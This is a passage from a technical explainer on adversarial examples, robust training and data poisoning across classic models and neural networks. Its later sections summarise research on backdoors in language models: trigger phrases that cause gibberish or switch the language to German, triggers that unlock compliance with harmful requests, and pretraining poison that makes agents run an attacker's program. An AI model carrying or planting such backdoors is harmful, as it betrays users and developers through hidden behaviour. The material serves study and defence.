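Finding the exact change that maximizes the loss is too hard, so the training algorithm attacks the current model, trains it on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack, weighting clean and altered images equally. The error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped. Most later versions use multi-step attacks, and the best also train on extra images produced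 by generative models.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares how well networks resist such attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under a set of strong attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares 18 networks from the leaderboard. The ordinarily trained one labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Two networks from 2020 reach 43.21% and 60.04%, and one of the strongest, from 2023, still reaches only 71.07%.

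These are upper limits, since a better attack might succeed more often, and they apply only to changes of the tested size. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, but changes of up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10 could still manipulate the features the networks relied on.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

Larger networks gain more from adversarial training, and Bubeck and Sellke offer a reason in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). A network needs roughly n parameters (adjustable weights) to fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke prove that for many kinds of data, it needs about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in the data, to fit the examples smoothly, so that a small change in the input never changes the output much.

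The argument is easiest to follow if the labels are random. In many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match a random mixture of labels. If L is the function's greatest steepness, its chance of matching all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², so the steepness must be at least about

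√(nd/p).

MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. By this rough formula, a network with a hundredth of that many parameters would have to be about ten times as steep somewhere as one with 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke note that digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and lower the requirement to between 1 and 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that 10 to 100 billion parameters are needed, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

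The theorem covers networks that fit some of the noise in their training labels, so stopping training earlier could avoid the problem. It also depends on an assumption about how the data are spread. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption but proves only a minimum steepness of about √(n/p), so for some data n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the law to common classification losses. But having enough parameters only makes a smooth fit possible, and ordinary training may still produce a steep one.

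### More features than dimensions

A network can also store more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from any given input, so they can share directions with little confusion. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features as arrows 120° apart. Each arrow overlaps the other two by −½, so the layer's reading of the first feature is

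first − ½ × second − ½ × third.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can change this reading by 0.2, twice as much as if each feature had its own dimension. With thousands of features, many small overlaps can add up to a large error.

In the small networks studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives evidence that superposition causes this vulnerability. Making features rarer in its experiments increased both superposition and vulnerability, except for one dip in vulnerability when features formed opposite pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the work to image classifiers. It concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but does not claim that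 vulnerability requires superposition.

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should always reduce it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was hard for the network's size, but on easy tasks the network could store more features instead. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) describes the evidence from deep networks as more indirect than the evidence from toy models, because it relies on substitute measures of superposition.

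### Concepts that are too broad

Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks accept far too many images as examples of each concept. They started with random noise and altered it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a particular object, such as a cat. They then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the images generated with an ordinary network varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 directions by the same measure and 20 by another. A set that extends in nearly every direction fills much of image space, so any picture is likely to lie close to it.

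Among the 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had concepts with fewer dimensions, down to about 250. For the most robust networks, some of the altered noise began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

This is a correlation, and the method itself produces part of it. The search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network's confidence is high. If a tiny change is enough to reach that confidence, the results are still almost pure noise and must vary in nearly as many directions. The high count is therefore partly another measurement of the sensitivity it is meant to explain.

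### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, so an attacker can develop examples on a substitute model. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two halves of MNIST with no images in common. Adversarial digits made for one network, with the changes enlarged to about 0.1 per pixel, fooled a network of a different size trained on the same half 96–98% of the time. They fooled networks trained on the other half 22–50% of the time, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size. In this test, sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design.

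Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to different models learning similar, nearly linear functions. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to fragile features that the models share. When they trained five network designs on the images that looked mislabelled, the designs that learned most from those images were also most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. Nakkiran's examples also fit this explanation, since they didn't transfer and a new network learned little from them.

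The transfer of adversarial examples between networks suggests that many of the exploited patterns come from the data, while examples that fool only one network point to accidents of its training. But the learning algorithm still determines how much a network relies on fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove these patterns from the data by rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this and allowed changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained fragile features, which ordinary training does not discourage a network from using.

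## Are nearest neighbours, decision trees and forests safer?

Linear models, SVMs and neural networks all compute weighted sums. One extreme training point can therefore shift the weights behind every prediction, and many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Nearest neighbours and decision trees predict from the training examples that most resemble the input, which makes them much less sensitive to extreme training points. But attackers can exploit them in other ways, and ordinary trees are unusually easy to evade.

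### One point, one region

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives a new input the majority label of the k stored examples closest to it. With k = 1, each training point decides the labels of only the inputs closer to it than to any other training point.

The three positive points at −34 reversed a linear classifier whose clean data lay at 1 and −1. In a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, the same points affect only inputs below −17.5, where there are no clean examples. Moving them further out makes them even less useful to the attacker.

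Random label flips also do limited damage. If training and test examples come from the same source, each training point is equally likely to be a test input's nearest neighbour. With k = 1, flipping 5% of the labels at random in a two-class problem therefore changes about 5% of the predictions.

An attacker who can insert points has a stronger option when the data have many features. Suppose the examples of one class have 784 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two such examples are typically √(2 × 784), or about 40, apart, but each is only about √784 = 28 from the class average. A single mislabelled point at the average would be the nearest neighbour of almost every new example of that class, so the classifier would get almost all of them wrong. The effect is weaker for real images, which vary in far fewer independent ways, and a larger k forces the attacker to add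 several copies. Still, nearest neighbours is safe from a single inserted point only when that point is far from the data.

Targeted attacks are even simpler. With k = 1, the attacker adds one copy of the chosen input with the wrong label. With k = 5, three copies are enough. An attacker who can only flip labels must reverse the majority among the neighbours, which also takes three flips if all five agree. Neither attack changes the average error much.

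### How robustness depends on k

Evasion is harder the further an attacker has to move an input to change its label. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proved that for nearest-neighbour classifiers this distance depends heavily on k, the number of neighbours used to choose the label.

If k stays fixed, more training data can make the classifier easier to evade. Suppose that k = 3 and that a random 10% of the labels in some region are negative. About one group of three neighbours in a thousand is entirely negative. As the training set grows, these groups become more closely packed, so an attacker can reach one by moving a positive input a shorter distance. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri show that this distance shrinks to zero wherever both labels are possible. Measuring accuracy does little to reveal this weakness. In the example,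 a classifier with k = 1 would be right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for the best possible rule.

The problem disappears if k grows at least in proportion to √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n the number of training examples. For every input, the share of each label among the neighbours is then close to that label's true probability, and the classifier becomes about as robust as the best possible rule. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so √(dn log n) is about 23,000, more than a third of the training set. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, but Wang and colleagues consider such values of k too large to use in practice. Whether robustness requires them is an open question.

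They propose cleaning the training set and then using k = 1. Their method keeps every point whose label agrees with a clear majority of its neighbours and with the majority labels around all other points within a distance r. It then keeps as many of the remaining points as it can without leaving two oppositely labelled points within r of each other. In tests with several standard attacks, this worked better than ordinary nearest neighbours on artificial data with two features and on measurements of abalone shells with seven. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, it was slightly less accurate against small changes and more accurate against large ones. The MNIST test used only 2,000 training images, which is few for 784 pixels, and the theory assumes plentiful data.

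Other researchers are more optimistic about nearest neighbours. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) reports that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue the method is naturally robust under certain assumptions, because each training point's region extends in directions where the data don't vary. Tanay and Griffin found that other classifiers' boundaries tilt along these directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's view is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, who also prove that nearest neighbours are robust well inside regions where the label is certain.

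### Thresholds that tiny changes can cross

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the prediction. The training algorithm builds the tree from the top. It tries many features and thresholds, picks the split that best separates the classes, and repeats the process on the two resulting groups.

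A decision tree split that compares a feature with a threshold depends only on the order of the feature's values, so a value of a million counts as just one more on the high side, as it does for the median. But the tree's output can change abruptly at the threshold. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.4999 and the threshold is 0.5, adding 0.0002 sends the image down the other branch, possibly to a different label.

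A tree's output is flat between thresholds, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. With a single tree, the attacker can instead search the leaves with the desired label for the one that takes the smallest changes to reach. Most practical systems add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, though, and different trees may test the same feature at different thresholds.

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that even deciding whether any input gets a given label from a collection of decision trees is NP-complete. They started from a standard hard problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, and turned each clause into a small tree. Each tree adds 1 to the score if its clause holds and subtracts the total number of clauses if it doesn't, so the score is positive only if every clause holds.

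As with the fewest label flips against a linear classifier, hardness in the worst case gives little protection in practice. Kantchelian and colleagues express the attack as a mixed integer linear program, a type of problem for which good commercial solvers exist:

1. For each threshold in the trees, a variable equal to 0 or 1 records which side of it the altered input is on.
2. Constraints keep these variables consistent, since a pixel below 0.3 is also below 0.5, and select the matching leaf in each tree.
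3. Another constraint requires the scores of the selected leaves to add up to the wrong label.
4. The solver finds the solution closest to the original input.

The result is the smallest change that works, whereas most attacks on neural networks find only a change that works.

The researchers trained several kinds of model to tell 2s from 6s in MNIST. On the test images, 1,000 boosted trees (each trained to correct the errors of those before it) misclassified 0.25%, and a random forest of 80 trees misclassified 0.20%. A neural network and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel did about as well, while linear classifiers misclassified 1.5%. The researchers then attacked 100 images that every model had classified correctly. They measured the number of pixels altered, the sum of the changes, their overall length, and the largest change to any pixel. The tree models were the easiest to fool by all four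 measures.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the trees, because the attacks on the neural network and the Gaussian SVM were not exact and may have missed smaller changes that would have fooled those models. But the attacks on the linear classifiers were exact, and those models were still harder to fool than the trees. This result counts against the idea that adversarial examples exist only because models are too linear.

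### Choosing splits with the attacker in mind

An ordinary tree learner scores a split by how well it separates the training points and ignores how close they are to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with ten points. A split on one feature classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker could push every one onto the wrong side. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but it still gets seven right under the same attack.

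Their learner scores each possible split by its worst case. Any training point within a distance ε of the threshold could end up on either side, so the learner looks for the arrangement of these points that makes the split least useful. Finding the exact worst case is too slow, so for boosted trees the learner tries only four arrangements: leaving the nearby points where they are, moving them all left, moving them all right, or moving each to the opposite side.

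The table compares ordinary and robust splits. The last two columns give the average size of the smallest successful attack, measured as the largest change to any one feature, where features range from 0 to 1. These figures come from Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method.

| Model and data | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, robust (%) | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
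| Boosted trees, MNIST 2–6 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| Random forest, MNIST 2–6 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 0.121 | 0.341 |
| Boosted trees, breast cancer | 96.4 | 97.8 | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Boosted trees, diabetes | 77.3 | 78.6 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Boosted trees, cod-rna | 96.5 | 88.0 | 0.034 | 0.054 |

On MNIST, robust splits made the boosted trees about five times as hard to fool with almost no loss of accuracy. On cod-rna, a dataset with only eight features, they reduced accuracy by 8.5 points and increased the change needed to fool the trees by only 0.02. Ordinary boosted trees remained much easier to fool than robust ones, however shallow they were.

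The exact method is too slow for the largest models, so Chen and colleagues tested those with an approximate attack. With all ten digits, the average change needed rose from 0.072 to 0.373, and accuracy stayed at 98.0%. These figures probably overstate the robustness of both models, because on the ordinary boosted trees for 2s and 6s, the approximate attack needed an average change of 0.168, while the exact method needed only 0.064.

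Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier tried a form of adversarial training. In each round of boosting, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to fool the current trees, then added the altered images to the training set for the next tree. The final model had an error of 0.20% and resisted changes to a few pixels better than any other model they tested. But it was easier to fool than the original trees by the other three measures. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the first few trees, which stay in the final model, never train on the adversarial examples found later. Robust splitting protects every tree, including those first few.

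### Boosting and random noise

Many boosting algorithms combine simple classifiers by a weighted vote and, like linear models, choose the weights to minimise a convex loss. AdaBoost uses the loss exp(−score) for a positive example and exp(score) for a negative one. A positive example with a score of −3 therefore has a loss of about 20, so a few wrong labels can strongly affect the vote. Researchers designed variants such as LogitBoost and MadaBoost with losses that rise more slowly, partly to make boosting less sensitive to noise.

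Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that no such change is enough as long as the loss, which they call the "potential", is convex. For any smooth convex loss that falls towards zero as the fit improves, and any noise rate below one half, they construct a dataset that the booster learns perfectly without noise. When labels flip at random at that rate, the booster gets half the examples wrong.

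The dataset has two features, which also serve as the simple classifiers, and four examples, all positive:

- one at (1, 0), which is easy to classify with confidence;
- two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number;
- one at (γ, 5γ).

The weights (1, 0) give every example a positive score, so a perfect classifier exists. Suppose that γ = 0.01 and a tenth of the labels are wrong, with each example appearing nine times with the correct label and once with the wrong one. AdaBoost can't make the first weight large, because the mislabelled copy of the easy example would then have a very large loss. The first weight that minimises the loss on the easy example alone is about 1.1. With weights of 1.1 and 0, the other three examples score only 0.011 each, and the total loss is 35.7.

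Raising the second weight lowers this total, because it raises the score of the example at (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it lowers the score of each of the two examples at (γ, −γ). The total loss reaches its minimum of 34.6 at weights of about 1.1 and 10.4. Both examples at (γ, −γ) then have negative scores, so the booster misclassifies two of the four examples.

This doesn't contradict Diochnos's result that random noise is harmless with enough data, because that result concerned learners that minimise the number of disagreements. A convex loss also depends on how badly each example fits. In Long and Servedio's construction, minimising this loss produces many small errors in order to avoid a few very large ones. Stopping training early or limiting the total weight doesn't help.

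The theorem is about the worst case, and its dataset depends on both the loss and the noise rate. Long and Servedio also ran experiments on 100 random datasets of a related design with 10% noise. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost and slightly lower for the two algorithms with gentler losses, at 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. The true rule would have disagreed with only about 10% of the labels.

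The theorem does not apply to some boosters, such as BrownBoost, whose loss isn't convex. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost resisted random noise. Changing the kind of model can also prevent the failure. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, kept the convex loss and the general boosting method but built a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a weighted vote over the two features. Both made the best possible predictions on Long and Servedio's data at every noise level tested.

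That dataset is very easy for a tree because all the true labels are positive, so a tree with a single leaf can predict the majority label. But the conclusion also holds for a harder version, in which every positive example has a negative mirror image on the opposite side of the origin. The weighted vote still fails, while a tree can separate the classes with one split on the first feature. Mansour and colleagues prove their results only for the training data, so they don't show how well boosted trees would predict new examples after training on noisy labels.

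### Forests and label flipping

A random forest trains many trees, each on a random sample of the data and with a random choice of features at each split, and takes a vote. A wrong label may mislead some of the trees, but the others can outvote them. Khan and Abusaqer's experiments with random label flips fit this explanation. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. (Fashion-MNIST is their set of clothing pictures.)

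| Data and share of labels flipped | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | 2.40 | 2.75 | 0.55 |
| MNIST, 10% | 4.15 | 3.55 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, 20% | 7.05 | 4.95 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | 1.90 | 5.15 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 3.20 | 6.60 | 0.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 5.00 | 6.00 | 0.20 |

The forest had 100 trees and was the most accurate model before the flips. Its losses in accuracy are too small to rank. On the clothing pictures, it classified 14 fewer of the 2,000 test images correctly after 5% of the labels were flipped, but only 4 fewer after 20% were flipped, which must be chance. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so they could not average over repeated runs.

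With ten classes, random label flips are a much weaker test than flips an attacker chooses. Flipping 20% of the labels at random spreads them over nine wrong answers, so in an average class 80% of the labels stay correct and each wrong answer gets about 2%. An attacker with the same 1,600 flips (20% of 8,000 labels) could instead change 60% of the labels in each of three classes, always to the same wrong answer. A forest that followed the majority would then get most of those three classes wrong, for an error of roughly 30%. Khan and Abusaqer warn that their results don't show that forests are robust in general, and the same forests learned a hidden trigger almost perfectly.

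An optimised attack on trees needs a different method from those used on linear models, because the influence formula doesn't apply. Most small changes to the training data leave a tree's splits as they are, but if two possible splits are almost equally good, altering one label can change the chosen split and everything below it. The new split may be nearly as good as the old one, so the attacker has to find changes that do more harm.

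In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) present what they describe as the first poisoning attack designed for decision trees that assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The attack repeatedly looks for the training example whose poisoning would do the most damage. To estimate the damage, it retrains only the part of the tree that the change affects, starting with the examples for which this takes the least computation. A faster version stops the search early, which makes the attack practical on larger datasets. The researchers also extended the attack to random forests. Their attacks were more damaging than earlier methods, faster, or both. Two representative defences reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

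## Why can flexible models learn a hidden trigger without losing accuracy?

Voting among the trees in a random forest can cancel out scattered wrong labels, but not wrong labels that all follow one pattern. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates such a pattern by adding a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the training images and giving them all the same false label. If the attack works, the trained model still classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's label to almost any image with the square.

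A learner uses any pattern that reliably predicts the labels in its training set. The square predicts the label of every poisoned image, and it rarely or never occurs in clean images, so nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

### A feature that clean data leave unused

A linear model is enough to show this. Take the earlier clean data, with 50 points at x = 1 labelled +1 and 50 at x = −1 labelled −1. Add a second feature t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so t = 0 for every clean point. The model predicts the sign of wx + vt. An attacker adds k points with x = 1 and t = 1, all labelled −1. An SVM without a constant then minimises

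½(w² + v²) + C × [100 × max(0, 1 − w) + k × max(0, 1 + w + v)].

The clean points keep w at 1, but their loss doesn't depend on v. The SVM can therefore use v to fit the poison, and only the penalty ½v² resists. With C = 1, the results are:

| Poisoned points | w | v | Score at x = 1 without trigger | Score at x = 1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
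| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Two poisoned points are enough to make the model mislabel every positive input with the trigger, while every clean point keeps its old score. Without the trigger, the attacker's points had to outweigh the hundred clean ones. Here a million clean points would make no difference if C stayed the same. In terms of the influence formula, the clean data don't vary in the trigger's direction, so they offer no resistance. (If the designer penalises weights relative to the average loss instead of the sum, C shrinks as the training set grows, and the attacker needs proportionally more points.)

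### The same square in three kinds of model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). Their poisoned networks behaved normally on clean inputs but reliably misclassified inputs that contained the trigger.

Khan and Abusaqer tried a simple version of this attack on the data and models from their label-flipping experiments. They put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then added the square to test images from the other nine classes and measured how often the model assigned them to class 0. The table gives this success rate and the loss of accuracy on clean images, with 5% and 20% of the training images poisoned.

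| Data and model | Success, 5% (%) | Success, 20% (%) | Accuracy lost, 5% (points) | Accuracy lost, 20% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 98.6 | 98.8 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, random forest | 100 | 100 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 96.7 | 98.7 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 99.3 | 99.4 | 0.50 | 3.30 |
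| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 99.2 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The forest had resisted random label flips best, yet it was among the easiest models to backdoor. Most trees are trained on many poisoned images, and a split on a corner pixel separates those images from nearly all the others, so the trees learn the same false rule and vote the same way.

The two linear models may have been especially vulnerable because Khan and Abusaqer standardised the features by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a pixel is white in 5% of the images and black in the rest, its standard deviation is only 0.22, so a white value becomes about 4.4 after standardising. The square has nine such pixels, so even small weights on them add up to a large change in the score.

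Even the lowest poisoning rate in the experiment, 5%, is high, at about 400 of the 8,000 training images. The results therefore don't show how few poisoned images would be enough.

### Weaker triggers for models that learn features

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how the number of poisoned examples trades off against the strength of the trigger. The clean data form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves those examples a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. Unlike in the two-feature example, the clean data also vary in this direction, which weakens the poison's effect.

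In a linear model, poisoning a fraction π of the training examples with a trigger of strength α shifts the weights by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a new input moves that input by α, so its score changes in proportion to πα². If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger has to be ten times as strong to have the same effect.

Seddik and Seddik then let the model add the square of one learned feature to its score. If this feature lines up with the trigger, its weight grows in proportion to πα², and the trigger raises the squared feature by about α², so the score changes in proportion to πα⁴. With a hundredth of the poison, an attacker now needs a trigger only 3.2 times as strong to change the score by the same amount. On simulated data with the averages and spread of handwritten 3s and 8s, a trigger added to 1% of one class succeeded 97% of the time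 against the model with the squared feature, compared with 15% for a trigger of the same strength against the linear model.

Clean accuracy hardly changes in either model. To a first approximation, the poison shifts the scores of both clean classes so that one class gains as much accuracy as the other loses. The remaining change is proportional to the square of the amount of poison (π²), so halving the poison cuts that change to about a quarter.

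These formulas assume that the learned feature points in the best direction for the attacker. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction too, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. They also found that a weaker trigger was enough for ordinary neural networks when training could change their internal features than when those features were frozen.

### Why learners fit rare examples

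A designer could try to prevent backdoors by making the learner ignore patterns that occur in only a few examples, but some rare patterns are real. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argues that a learner may have to memorise rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. Informally, a learner memorises an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but probably would not if the example were left out of training.

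Feldman's argument concerns data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the data. Suppose that 500 rare bird species each account for one photograph in 10,000. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, about 184 of these species will appear exactly once. A learner that does not fit these single examples will probably get all 184 species wrong, which lowers test accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. A learner that memorises them has a chance of recognising those species when they appear again.

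A learner can't identify in advance which rare examples are useful, and this helps an attacker. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, rare mislabelled examples influence the model's predictions on those same examples as strongly as useful rare ones do. The learner might therefore fit images with a white square and the label 0 just as it would fit an unusual way of drawing a zero.

The argument has limits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising hurts accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. Memorising individual examples is also not enough for a backdoor, because the trigger has to work on inputs the attacker never poisoned. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine memorised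 rare features in new ways. This would help with ordinary predictions, but it could also let a trigger work on new inputs.

Backdoors may also be easier to learn than real rare cases. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, and that in its tests, most low-loss training examples were poisoned. This is plausible because one feature predicts the label of every poisoned example, whereas a rare bird may share few obvious features with anything else in the training set.

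### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can strengthen or weaken a backdoor, depending on the kind of data. In one experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* took a network trained on MNIST and continued its training on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then labelled 9.8% of new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 more images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

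The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the extra clean images, but those images changed how widely it worked. Without them, every 0 to 4 in this stage of training had the label 7, so the network could fit the false labels using the shapes of the digits. Once clean images of those digits were included, only the patch predicted the false label.

The effect was stronger in a language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers from a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The prompts for these lists all contained the name "Michael", and the lists contained no German. The trained model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered 72% of prompts containing "Michael" in German and none of the others.

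They explain this with a linear regression that penalises large weights and has two features, one for the kind of task and one for the trigger. Every poisoned example has both. The task feature is larger, so a small weight on it is enough to fit the poison, and the penalty favours that solution. Clean examples of the same task push this weight back towards zero, leaving the trigger to explain the behaviour. When the trigger appears in an ordinary conversation, the fraction of the behaviour that appears is

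L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is 1 if the clean task is identical to the poisoned one and 0 if it is unrelated. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty holds back the task and trigger weights. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6%, however many clean ones there are.

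The formula doesn't explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data. The researchers offer it only as a simplified hypothesis.

### Counting poisoned documents

Language models learn from so much text that even a small percentage of it is more than most attackers could write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows with the amount of training text. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text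 and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, producing 72 models in total.

The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a fairly harmless behaviour. Success was measured by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 was enough for noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although these documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

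In other tests from the same study, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, so that it complied with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

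One possible reason, as in the two-feature SVM, is that clean text without the trigger gives the model little information about how to respond to it. The researchers propose that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison. They also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Seddik and Seddik propose their squared feature as another mechanism, but it doesn't predict a constant number of poisoned examples, because their formula requires a trigger about twice as strong if the poison's share falls to a twentieth.

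*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 would have been almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The runs give only limited evidence on whether adding clean data weakens a backdoor, because the number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181.

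The original study didn't test whether backdoors from early training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a backdoor meant to trigger a more complex behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

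With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any of the three sizes. The behaviour was different from the one in the earlier result and the models went through much more training afterwards, so the two results don't contradict each other. A larger fixed number of poisoned documents didn't have a constant effect either. With 50,000 and the same kind of trigger, agents using the smallest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 0.6% of prompts, compared with 20.8% for the middle model and 0.8% for the largest. Hu and colleagues had the resources to run each test only once, so some of this variation may be chance.

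When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, a more effective trigger succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13%, 52% and 93% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. A single attempt on the largest model succeeded only 51% of the time. The poison had no clear effect on the models' general ability. Before the later training, the largest models averaged 58.5% on standard tests with poison and 58.3% without it.

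Larger models don't always retain more of the effect of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned text to make models prefer one named entity over another, without a trigger. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. These models were mostly smaller than those of Hu and colleagues, and a general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a trigger that never appears in the later data.

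### How general damage grows with the poison

Poison can also make a language model slightly worse at everything. Halder and colleagues measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of an identical model trained without poison. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

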